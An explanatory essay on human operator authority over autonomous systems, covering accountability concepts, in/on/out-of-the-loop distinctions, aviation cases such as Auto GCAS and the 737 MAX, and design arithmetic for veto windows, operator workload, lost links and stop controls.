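# Human Operator Authority in Autonomous Systems: The Accountable Operator and Meaningful Human Control

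## What operator authority means and where the requirement came from

Human operator authority is the power of an identified person to direct an autonomous system and to stop it. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses some of its own actions while it runs, such as a drone that plots its own route, a crewless ship that steers around traffic, a weapon that selects a target, or a software agent that carries out a task on someone's computer. Engineers, regulators and armed forces often insist that such a system have a human operator with this power. They usually also want the operator, or the operator's organisation, to be accountable for what the system does.

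The requirement grew out of two older practices. Ships' captains, and later aircraft captains, held command by law and were accountable for how they used it. Separately, in the 1960s and 1970s, engineers who built remotely controlled machinery worked out how one person could oversee a computer that did the detailed work. Much of today's vocabulary comes from these practices. People often use its main terms interchangeably, but many later disagreements depend on the differences between them.

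### Authority, responsibility, accountability and control

*Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a 2023 aviation white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, defines authority as the power to give orders or make decisions. It defines responsibility as the duty to carry an assigned task through to a successful end, and ties it closely to authority because a person can hardly finish a job without the power to make the choices it involves. Accountability is the obligation to answer for an action that a responsible party took. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1*, a 2025 NASA study by Lacher, Wing and colleagues of aircraft that keep themselves clear of other traffic, uses the same definitions but extends accountability to actions not taken.

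Control is harder to define. Blanks and colleagues define only "operational control", which in US aviation law means the exercise of authority over starting, conducting or ending a flight. That is close to a right, whereas in most arguments about autonomous machines, control means the practical ability to change what the system does. John McDermid, who directed a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, sets out the conditions for this ability in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019). People can override a machine only if they have the time, knowledge and skill to do so. Someone with a stop button but only half a second to use it has authority but, for practical purposes, no control. McDermid adds that the knowledge should come from somewhere other than the machine, because otherwise the person may just click OK on whatever it proposes.

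Suppose a surveying company flies a self-steering drone along the front of an office tower to photograph cracks. A remote pilot on the pavement has the authority to order it to land at any moment, and a second crew member has the responsibility for watching the gap between drone and building and calling out if it gets too small. A reflection causes a sensor error, and within a second the drone swerves into a window. In that second only the drone's own software could have changed its path, so the software had control. The company is accountable because it promised the building's owner a safe survey and now has to explain the broken glass. This could happen without anyone being careless, because the drone moved faster than the people around it could react.

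A US regulator would look first at the pilot. The small-drone rule, set out in *Remote pilot in command* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), makes the remote pilot "directly responsible" for the drone and gives the pilot the final say over it, whatever the software was doing. The pilot may therefore have to answer to the regulator while the company answers to its client. Lacher and colleagues break accountability into three questions: who is accountable, to whom, and for what. They distinguish it from liability, the legal obligation to pay for damage. Courts would use tort law, not aviation regulations, to decide who pays for the window.

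Blanks and colleagues accept that people can delegate authority and responsibility to automation, but they place accountability only with a human or an organisation of humans. They say this "seems logical" and argue for it only briefly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took the same position in its July 2024 roadmap on AI safety. Lacher (2024), in *Accountability for AI Enabled Systems Used in Critical Decision-making*, quotes the agency's statement that AI "is not accountable for anything".

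For each function, Lacher lists who performs it and, separately, who is accountable for it. When pilots fly by sight, they perform every step of avoiding other aircraft and are accountable for all of them. When they fly on instruments, air traffic controllers take over most of the steps. In the automated mode that NASA is studying, software performs much of the work, and someone else has to be accountable for it.

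### Who counts as the operator

"Operator" has at least three meanings. In ordinary engineering usage, it means the person at the console. In a military unit, that person may have little say over whether the system is used, because a commander authorises its use. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, refers to commanders and operators separately. In aviation law, the operator is the organisation or person that runs the flights. Blanks and colleagues warn that the word "is not a euphemism for a 'pilot'". Airlines and air ambulance services are operators in this sense, and so is an owner who flies alone, who is both operator and pilot. A larger organisation exercises operational control mostly on the ground, by writing procedures, training staff and checking the aircraft. Its dispatchers and pilots then apply the procedures and training to individual flights.

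Under US airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the company that holds the operating certificate is responsible for operational control, while the pilot in command has "full control and authority" in the operation of the aircraft during flight time. Either could fairly be called the operator, so it is clearer to reserve "operator" for the person who directs or supervises a system in use, and to say "commander" or "organisation" when those are meant.

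An accountable-operator model is an arrangement in which one identified person or organisation may start, direct and stop an autonomous system and answers for its conduct. This is a working definition, because no single source defines the phrase. The authority to start, direct and stop the system closely matches the aviation idea of operational control, to which the definition adds accountability. "May" here means only that the operator has authority. A person could meet the definition on paper and still be unable to affect the machine, so some writers add the standard of meaningful human control.

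### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in "human in the loop" is a control loop: sense, decide, act, and repeat. Lacher and colleagues describe four positions a person can have in relation to this loop and give an aircraft example of each.

With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot perform the function until the person acts. A navigation system may help a pilot work out a heading, but the pilot still has to choose it. With a human *on* the loop, the automation acts by itself while the person watches and can take over at any time, as with an autopilot. Lacher and colleagues add a human *over* the loop, who can guide the system but cannot take full control. The remote pilot of a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, can send it a new waypoint or heading but cannot move its control surfaces directly. A human *out* of the loop can only switch the function on or off. The computer that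 regulates fuel flow in most modern jet engines works this way, and because it has no manual override, its failure causes the engine to fail.

Most of these examples could occur in one cockpit. Within the same minute, an airline captain can be in the loop for choosing a heading, on the loop for holding it and out of the loop for fuel flow. The question of whether "the aircraft" has a human in the loop therefore has no definite answer.

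*What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card prepared with the British defence laboratory Dstl, gives a sharper example: the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds another aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates how to intercept it. The same missile has a human in the loop if the loop means the decision to launch, but not if it means the steering.

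The phrase becomes useful when someone specifies the decision involved, as in "in the loop *for releasing the weapon*" or "on the loop *for holding the course*". Even then, a person's place can change during an operation. Military drafters have mostly avoided the expression. According to the card, it does not appear in formal British doctrine and appears only once in US defence strategy and policy, in a 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

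### Supervisory control and the ten levels

The talk of loops is based on an engineering idea called supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in the US National Research Council workshop report *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain it by analogy with a manager and staff, and credit Ferrell and Sheridan's 1967 work. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. The person sets goals and makes occasional adjustments, while the computer runs the continuous cycle of sensing and correcting.

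Sheridan and Hennessy saw this as a third wave in the design of control systems since the Second World War. Designers first concentrated on displays and controls, then on the joint behaviour of a person and a machine in manual control. Computers changed the person's work to planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to stop the automatic doors from closing. They acknowledged that little was known about designing the harder cases, and observed that government and industry were under pressure to adopt the technology whether or not the science was ready.

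The best-known product of this work is a ten-level scale describing how much of a job the computer does. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) developed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table below paraphrases the levels from the version in Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), *Human control of AI systems*.

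| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to implement |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also recommends an option, which the person may ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects an action; the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
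| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in good time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only when the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, and whether to report it |

The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most for operator authority. If a distracted person does nothing, a level 5 system waits and a level 6 system goes ahead. The person is "in the loop" for that action at level 5 and "on the loop" at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of the action afterwards, if at all.

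Engineers and armed forces used the scale widely, but its standing has declined. Tsamados and colleagues report that nobody produced proper guidance on how to apply it in different settings and even its originators came to rely on it less. Critics have complained that it has thin empirical support and leaves out moral responsibility. The second complaint bears directly on accountability. The scale describes how a person and a computer divide a task, but two systems at level 6 could have entirely different arrangements for who answers when the task goes wrong.

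### The pilot in command

In aviation law, the answer to that question was the pilot in command. The US rule, 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), makes that pilot directly responsible for how the aircraft is flown and the "final authority" on the matter. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any of the general flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires. A pilot who does so must send the head of the FAA a written report on request. *Who's the Boss*, from the pilots' association AOPA, compares this power to that of captains in the days of sail.

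The three paragraphs depend on one another. Nobody can write rules for every emergency, so someone present needs the power to deviate from them, and the duty to explain gives that person a reason not to use that power lightly. The explanation can also help others learn. Lacher and colleagues describe accountability in aviation chiefly as a way of learning from what went wrong, although they acknowledge that clear rules about who is accountable also give regulators a basis for enforcement.

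Blanks and colleagues point out that current regulations give this emergency power to an individual, the pilot in command, and not to the company. The captain keeps it even while a co-pilot or autopilot is flying. They suggest distinguishing more clearly between control authority, which automation can increasingly take over, and command authority, which may have to stay with a person. The European Union's aviation safety agency has made the same distinction, writing in an opinion that "a human is always in command".

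The US small-drone rule repeats the formula almost word for word. Someone must designate a remote pilot in command before or during the flight, and that pilot is the final authority as to the operation of the drone. A captain in a conventional cockpit usually has the controls within reach, so legal authority and practical control tend to go together. However, a remote pilot who supervises several self-flying aircraft has legal authority over them but can control them only as far as the design allows. Blanks and colleagues leave open how command changes when one pilot has charge of more than one flight, and whether a pilot could exercise command in advance by configuring the software before take-off.

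People who want an accountable human disagree about who should take the captain's place and what that person must be able to do. Some argue that a human operator should have the final say. US military policy relies on the judgment of commanders and operators over the use of force. Advocates of meaningful human control care less about who holds authority than about whether that person understood the situation and could have changed the outcome. Others, many of them in civil aviation, would make the organisation the accountable operator because it chooses, configures and maintains the machine.

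## The case for giving a human operator the final say

The most developed defence of operator authority comes from civil aviation. Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, had worked with pilots, air traffic controllers and manufacturers for 35 years when he wrote *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). He was responding to the US airline industry's complaint that there was no scientific basis for dividing tasks between pilot and machine. Billings accepted that highly automated airliners were at least as safe as older ones, but he worried about a newer kind of accident, in which the automation worked as designed and the pilots misunderstood what it was doing. He expanded the argument in a 1997 book, *Aviation Automation*.

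### From responsibility to command

Billings starts from the legal fact that the pilot in command bears ultimate responsibility for a safe flight. He treats this as axiomatic and infers that the pilot must also command the automation. Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls Billings applying the same reasoning to air traffic controllers. If something goes wrong, people will hold the controller responsible, which is fair only if the controller had full authority over it.

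The other principles concern what a person needs in order to command. The first is involvement, which means that the pilot either flies the aircraft or actively manages whatever is flying it. In 1985, the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 near San Francisco compensated for a failed engine without the crew noticing. When it reached the limit of what it could correct, the aircraft rolled into a dive. Billings thinks such accidents happened partly because pilots had become too remote from the details. He doubts that inventing tasks to keep pilots involved would help, because pilots resent such tasks and find ways around them.

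A pilot has to be informed to be involved. Billings writes that without information about the flight, a pilot's decisions become almost random, although too much information can be just as dangerous. The pilot also needs information about the automation, because computers fail and the pilot must be able to tell when they have. That is possible only if the automation normally behaves predictably. Some aircraft had a device that levelled them off at a chosen altitude, but they climbed towards it so fast that pilots doubted they would stop. The pilots intervened to slow the climb, and this switched off the device.

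Billings adds that the automation should monitor the pilots as well, since people also fail.

Most of this is practical advice about what a commander needs, and researchers can test it. But the first step is a claim about fairness, and someone could accept it and conclude instead that if pilots cannot really command the machine, perhaps somebody else should be responsible for it. Billings had little reason to consider this, because aviation law had already settled who was responsible. The law is often less settled for newer machines, so the case for giving the operator the final say needs more support. Its defenders have five further arguments.

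### Only people can answer to the law

A court can imprison a person or order a company to pay compensation, but it has no comparable sanction for a flight computer. Someone therefore has to be held responsible for what the machine does, and it seems unfair to choose a person who had no power over it.

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Jensen and Sharp apply this to weapons. They do not oppose autonomy, and they expect armed forces to field weapons that attack without a person's approval, which they think the law of armed conflict probably allows. But they want commanders to be able to intervene, because nobody can hold commanders responsible for a weapon they cannot at least turn off.

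This is weaker support for the operator's final say than it first appears. An off switch gives much less power than the final say over each action. The law also treats companies as persons, so a manufacturer or an airline could be held accountable instead of the operator. The argument establishes that a human being or a human organisation must be accountable, but it gives no particular reason to choose the person at the controls.

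### No specification covers every case

Engineers can only design for situations they have thought of. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and the debris cut all the hydraulic lines. The crew lost normal flight controls and had no procedure for this. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and got the aircraft to the runway at Sioux City, Iowa. It broke up on landing, but more than half the people on board survived. Billings cites this accident among his reasons for keeping a human in charge.

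He attributes such feats to human abilities, like reasoning under uncertainty, that he thought computers might never match. AI systems now work on many problems that nobody programmed them to solve, so the case for the operator can no longer depend on a fixed list of human talents. A better reason for giving a person the final say is that they may have different information from the machine and make different mistakes.

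The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. The satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that ground radar had detected nothing and that the satellite system was new. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning. Jensen and Sharp, who tell the story without naming Petrov, credit his decision with averting a nuclear war.

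That probably claims too much. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors, who would have had to act on his report, might have had the same doubts. The case does show that a person can catch an error that the machine's designers missed, but not how often this happens. Giving people the final say does more good than harm only if the errors they correct outweigh the correct decisions they overturn, and Petrov's case is a single example of a corrected error, famous because he was right. The result may also have depended on who was on duty. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to obey orders, and that it was lucky he had the shift.

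In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still argues that in close ground combat people should keep the decision to kill, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open sky or at sea. He also thinks software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome.

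The two men differed largely in the information they had. Petrov had reasons for doubt that came from outside the satellite system, whereas everything Ramos heard supported the same conclusion. Doing nothing was also a fairly safe option for Petrov. A nuclear launch cannot be undone, so a human veto may be worth having even if people rarely use it well. This argument for a veto is much weaker where hesitation is itself dangerous.

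### Breaking a rule for good reason

Sometimes designers foresee a situation and write a sensible rule for it, but following the rule in a particular case would do harm. Aviation law deals with this by letting the pilot in command break flight rules in an emergency. Billings wants pilots to be similarly free to exceed the limits that engineers build into the aircraft. He mentions a pilot who banked a wide-body airliner at 50 degrees, far more steeply than in a normal turn, to avoid a collision. Other crews had pulled up harder than their aircraft's rated limits allowed. In nearly all those cases, the aircraft was damaged but the crew recovered it.

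An engineer could write an exception to a rule for collisions, but an exception for "any good reason" is much harder to write because someone has to judge which reasons are good. A modern AI system might make that judgment quite well, but it could not be held accountable for the result. People tolerate a power to break rules partly because whoever uses it has to justify that use later.

Jensen and Sharp propose that someone who overrides a weapon without good grounds and makes matters worse should bear the responsibility. If the override was reasonable in the circumstances, they propose no penalty, even if it turned out badly. This seems right, and it matters for the design of any override, because an operator who expects punishment for every unlucky override will soon stop overriding.

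### Does having to answer make people more careful?

A person who may have to explain a bad outcome has a reason to check things properly. A pilot on board has an even stronger reason, since a crash would probably kill the pilot too. Billings worries that protective systems could weaken pilots' sense of responsibility, even though they remain responsible.

The evidence for this argument is mixed. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves people's thinking mainly when they know beforehand that they will have to justify their decision-making process to an audience whose opinion they cannot guess. People who expect others to judge them only by results may become defensive instead.

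Operators may protect themselves by agreeing with the machine, because if they turn out to be wrong they can point to its advice, an excuse they lose by overriding it. Accountability could therefore make operators less willing to use the final say. Jensen and Sharp expect people to become more hesitant to override weapons as the weapons prove more accurate. Being careful also does not make up for missing information. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, and there is no sign that he had been careless.

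### A moral version of the argument

Most of these reasons depend on what machines can do or on how the law currently works. Pope Leo XIV (2026) gives one that depends on neither in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech of 30 October to a meeting on AI at the Vatican. He said that machines are tools, not persons, and that they do not feel joy or pain or know from the inside what responsibility means. He warned that giving them legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave harmed people facing a "faceless entity".

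He went on to say that decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force must never be delegated and should always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. His examples included putting someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, which risks reducing a person to a piece of data.

The words "effective" and "informed" are close to Billings's requirements, but the Pope's reasoning is different. In his view, it would be wrong to put a machine in charge of someone's liberty even if it made fewer mistakes than a human judge. This will not persuade people who care only about results, but it may be the best argument for those who think a person is owed a human decision in such matters. The argument has little bearing on decisions such as how steeply an airliner should bank. It also does not settle who the human should be, and the Pope himself put more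 stress on institutions, independent supervision and clear ways of holding people to account.

### When the machine should overrule the operator

The main objection to giving operators the final say is that they sometimes make fatal mistakes that a machine could have prevented. Billings himself called human error the dominant cause of aircraft accidents.

Aircraft manufacturers have responded to this in different ways. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers also prevent the pilot from exceeding set limits on pitch, bank and the angle at which the wing meets the air, a feature engineers call envelope protection. A pilot can exceed the limits only by switching off parts of the flight-control computers or flying in conditions where the protection does not operate. With the protection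 working, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back without stalling the aircraft.

Boeing has traditionally preferred limits that the pilot can overpower. On the Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but a pilot who applies more force can bank further. Billings found a similar arrangement on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 and recommended it. He argued that hard limits put the designers, rather than the pilots, in ultimate command.

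He admitted that pilots so rarely need to exceed the limits in an emergency that there is little evidence either way. His example of the 50-degree turn is weaker than it looks because the A320 allows up to 67 degrees of bank. The crews who exceeded their aircraft's structural limits are better evidence for his view. But those incidents don't show how many stalls hard limits have prevented, and both designs have been in airline service for decades without either proving clearly safer. The disagreement is also narrow, because on either aircraft the pilot decides where to go and how to get there, and the limits matter only at the edge of safe flight.

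Fighter aircraft provide a stronger example of justified overruling. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Since late 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes.

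The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the system first prompts the pilot to act when it detects an imminent impact. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control, steers the aircraft away from the ground and then hands control back. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command states that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override it.

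Popular Science reports two cases in which the pilot had passed out from the force of a manoeuvre. The system took over about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and at about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft. Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count, crediting the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In May 2020 the company had counted ten pilots and nine aircraft. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy was preparing to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

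A rule that let those pilots die to preserve their authority would be hard to defend. An unconscious pilot still has the final say in law but cannot use it. Billings allowed for this when he wrote that automation should never assume command except in situations defined in advance, and that a person should then be able to countermand it easily. Auto GCAS fits that description well. University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* even applies the label "human-centered" to a prototype that monitors the pilot and steps in when needed.

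Boeing's 737 MAX had a system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could move the aircraft without the pilot's input. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times, but each time MCAS pushed it down again. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

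The same aircraft had had the same fault the day before. The crew on that flight, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. This stopped MCAS, but pilots who had never heard of the system had to work out the solution under pressure. Boeing later told airlines about the problem and the remedy. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser back by hand. All 157 people on board died.

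The captains of both flights legally had the final say until the end, but the Lion Air crew didn't have the knowledge to use it and the Ethiopian crew was physically unable to. Boeing's tradition of letting pilots override the machine didn't protect them either.

An operator does not need the final say at every moment. A machine may reasonably take over in an emergency that its designers defined in advance, provided the operator knows how it will behave, an alert operator can stop it, and it hands back control afterwards. Airbus's hard limits are a borderline case, because pilots know about them but cannot easily override them. Outside such emergencies, the case for a human veto is strongest when the operator has independent information and time to use it, and waiting is fairly safe. Billings put command first and derived his other requirements from it, but after the 737 MAX, an informed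 operator and a predictable machine look at least as important. The Lion Air captain had full legal authority but could not save the aircraft, whereas an informed pilot with a predictable machine can make good use of even a limited power to intervene.

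## How the requirement shapes a system's design

Operators' ability to use their final say depends largely on decisions engineers made years earlier, as it did on the 737 MAX. Designers who want an operator to have real authority need to ask, for each thing the machine does, whether a person could step in, what that person would know and how many seconds they would need.

In an invented example, a forest fire service buys drones that patrol a wooded valley, look for small fires with heat cameras and drop retardant on them. Each drone can fly alone for 120 seconds before it needs the operator, for instance because its software cannot classify a heat reading. Each interaction takes the operator 20 seconds. The service wants one operator to run as many drones as possible and to have authority over every drop. A misplaced drop could injure a walker, and a late one lets a fire spread.

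### Dividing the work into stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. A designer can set each stage anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. This is more precise than Sheridan's older ten-level scale, which gave a whole task one number.

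The fire drones can gather information fully automatically, because nobody needs to point the cameras by hand. Software can do most of the analysis, sorting hot spots into fires, chimneys and sun-warmed rocks. The fire service wants a person involved in the decision to drop, but the drones can then fly to the spot and open the tank automatically.

Automating the analysis takes away part of the operator's authority over the decision, even though the decision is still formally a human one. If the software labels a real fire as a chimney, the operator never sees it and can't decide what to do about it. A designer could reduce this problem by showing rejected hot spots as faint marks on the map and letting the operator open the original image.

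Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The fire operator no longer searches video for smoke but must now check the software's sorting, and someone has to design and staff that job too.

The stages work better as a checklist than as a prediction of what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with one of the approach's critics that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. More automation at every stage isn't necessarily the goal. Theunissen and Suarez, in the NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*, edited by Williams and Scharre, argue that the best design for many tasks combines human and automatic control.

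### Consent or exception

For each decision that involves a person, the designer then has to choose between level 5 (management by consent) and level 6 (management by exception) of the ten-level scale. At level 6, the machine goes ahead unless someone vetoes the action in time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a version of management by exception in a simulated attack on air defences. The computer armed and fired each drone's weapons once the preset rules of engagement allowed it, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each step.

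One system can require consent for some actions and work by exception for others. A fire drone can reasonably fly around a column of smoke by exception, because a needless detour does little harm. Dropping its load is harder, because a distracted operator creates danger under either rule. A drone that needs consent lets the fire grow, and one that works by exception may release its load over a walker. The fire service might require consent near footpaths and houses and allow exception on slopes where it has closed the trails. That seems better than a single rule for all drops, although it depends on an accurate map.

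Requiring an operator's consent for every action can make the work monotonous and tiring. Myhre, Hellandsvik and Petersen (2023), in *On the Foundation of Autonomous Mobility*, discuss a grade of ship automation in which a person must confirm each function before the system carries it out. They cite studies of fatigue from monotonous work and suggest that designers consider ruling out this arrangement altogether. That goes too far for rare, serious decisions, where each request is unusual enough to get some attention, but the warning is fair for a system that requires approval two hundred times a shift.

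### The time budget

A veto is useful only if it reaches the system before harm occurs. There must be enough time for the link to carry the proposal to the operator, for the operator to notice, understand, decide and act, and for the link to carry the veto back.

Suppose each fire drone alerts its operator ten seconds before releasing its load. The link takes half a second each way. The operator needs one second to notice the message, two to understand it, one to decide and one to press the button. The total is six seconds, which leaves four to spare.

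These figures are optimistic because they assume an operator who is already looking at the right screen and recognises the situation at once. In a real crisis, a person can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly, according to *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025). A veto window measured in seconds would not help an operator who first has to work out what is going on.

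When a human decision would take longer than the time available, a designer can sometimes have the machine alert the operator earlier. A fire drone that takes a minute to reach a fire could announce the drop when it sets off instead of when it arrives. The engineers could also shorten the operator's steps, for instance by including the picture of the target in the message. If neither is enough, the machine will have to act by itself, and the human decision must come earlier. A supervisor could approve drops in a closed area for the afternoon, under stated conditions. The supervisor then has authority over the policy but no control over the individual drop, and the designers should say so plainly.

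### How many machines one person can run

So far the operator has had one drone to think about. The standard estimate of how many vehicles a person can handle comes from Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a paper on controlling several robots at once. Their formula is

N = NT/IT + 1

where N is the number of vehicles, NT (neglect time) is how long a vehicle can do without attention, and IT (interaction time) is how long each interaction takes. For the fire drones this gives 120/20 + 1 = 7. While one drone flies alone for two minutes, the operator has time to deal with the other six, one after another, and gets back to the first just as it needs help.

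This timetable leaves no slack. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list the assumptions it depends on. Vehicles would have to need help one at a time, so that no queue formed. The operator could never be idle while a vehicle needed attention, and would always have to turn to the right one. Nehme and Cummings conclude that these assumptions cannot hold.

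Cummings and her colleagues therefore add a waiting time, WT, to the formula:

N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

WT covers time that a vehicle spends in a queue and time that it spends in trouble before the operator realises. The correction treats waiting as if it lengthened each interaction. The effect on the fire drones is large:

| Average wait before the operator attends to a drone | Most drones per operator |
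|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10 seconds | 5 |
| 20 seconds | 4 |
| 40 seconds | 3 |

To find out how long vehicles wait in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, most of them officers or officer trainees, each supervise four simulated drones. They compared four versions of the software, ranging from a plain table of times to the one that fired unless vetoed. Under heavy workload, including the waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36 percent with the most automated version and by as much as 67 percent with the others. Those percentages would reduce the fire service's seven drones to about four in the best case and two in the worst.

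Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that anything was wrong, but only 35 seconds in a queue while the operator was busy with another drone. A designer who only speeds up the interactions will therefore miss the larger problem. The figures are rough, since only three people used each version and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other tasks and offer the corrected formula as an upper limit, not a forecast.

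A separate check of the operator's workload supports this result. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Each fire drone takes up 20 seconds of the operator's time in every 140. Four drones would keep the operator busy 57 percent of the time and five would raise that to 71 percent, so four looks like a sensible limit.

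If the fire service runs seven drones anyway, the operator will be too late to veto four out of five drops. Seven drones take up all of the operator's time, so when one finds a fire and announces a drop, the operator is always dealing with another. A veto takes six seconds of the ten-second window, so it will work only if the operator finishes the current job within the first four. Jobs last 20 seconds and the window may open at any point during one, so the chance of that is 4 in 20.

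Cutting the number to four drones raises the chance of getting to the veto in time only to 60 percent, because the other three still occupy the operator half the time. An alarm could make the operator interrupt the current job, but then the other drone has to wait, and the operator needs time to adjust to the new situation. A 26-second window would give the operator time to finish any job and still deal with the veto, as long as only one drone announced a drop at a time. The designers could have calculated this before anyone built a drone.

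The formula has other limits. Drones of different types need different amounts of attention, and Nehme and Cummings point out that switching between unlike tasks takes extra time. They also note that fan-out does not measure whether the mission succeeds. A service could stay within its ceiling of four drones per operator and still have too few drones to find the fires.

### When the link fails

When its radio link drops out, a drone has to follow a plan written in advance. It can carry on, circle while it waits for the link to return, fly home or land. Each of these actions is sometimes wrong. A fire drone that flies home in a straight line may cross the path of a crewed water bomber, and one that lands may come down in the fire. Other people in the area also need to know the plan. In US airspace, large drones can broadcast transponder code 7400 so that air traffic controllers know the pilot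 has lost contact.

Lost links also affect the choice between consent and exception. A drone that needs consent will not drop anything while the link is down, because no approval can reach it. Under management by exception, the drone proceeds unless the operator vetoes the drop, and it cannot distinguish an operator who has no objection from one whose veto never arrived. A radio fault would therefore make the drone fully autonomous without anyone having chosen that. The remedy is for the control station to send a regular signal and for the drone to cancel any pending drop when that signal stops.

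A drone's backup plan for a lost control link can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, lost its link to its operators on a test flight from Maryland. A software fault prevented it from following its programmed route home. It flew 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control.

Limits on area and duration reduce the harm from such failures, especially if the software that enforces them is separate from the software that steers. The fire service could confine each drone to the valley and to an altitude band that crewed aircraft avoid. It could also make permissions expire, so that approval for an empty hillside on Friday afternoon does not still apply when walkers arrive on Saturday. Rødseth (2018) proposes a similar idea for ships, called "constrained autonomy", in *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic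 Factors*. The ship deals with problems itself within fixed limits and calls a person beyond them. Rødseth expects this to simplify both the operator's interface and the testing. Operators know roughly which problems will reach them, and testers have fewer situations to cover.

### Stopping safely

A stop control is useful only if it leaves the machine in a safe state. Cutting the power makes most factory robots safe, although machinery safety standards also provide for a controlled stop, in which the machine brakes before losing power. A drone that loses power in flight, however, falls on whatever is below.

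The fire operator therefore needs more than one kind of stop. The most useful is probably a button that cancels the drop and makes the drone hover. A separate command should make it land. A third, kept behind a cover for when the drone is about to hit someone, should cut the motors. Hovering is safe only until the battery runs low, so the drone also needs a plan for that. In the simulation that Cummings and Mitchell used, the emergency button deleted all of a drone's remaining targets and sent it straight back to base. The button was simple to use, but it ended the drone's mission.

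A stop command may have no effect if it passes through the program that has gone wrong, so engineers prefer to send it over a separate circuit or radio channel. The equivalent for a software agent is to cut off its access to accounts and files from outside, instead of instructing it to stop. Even then, someone may have to clean up a half-finished job.

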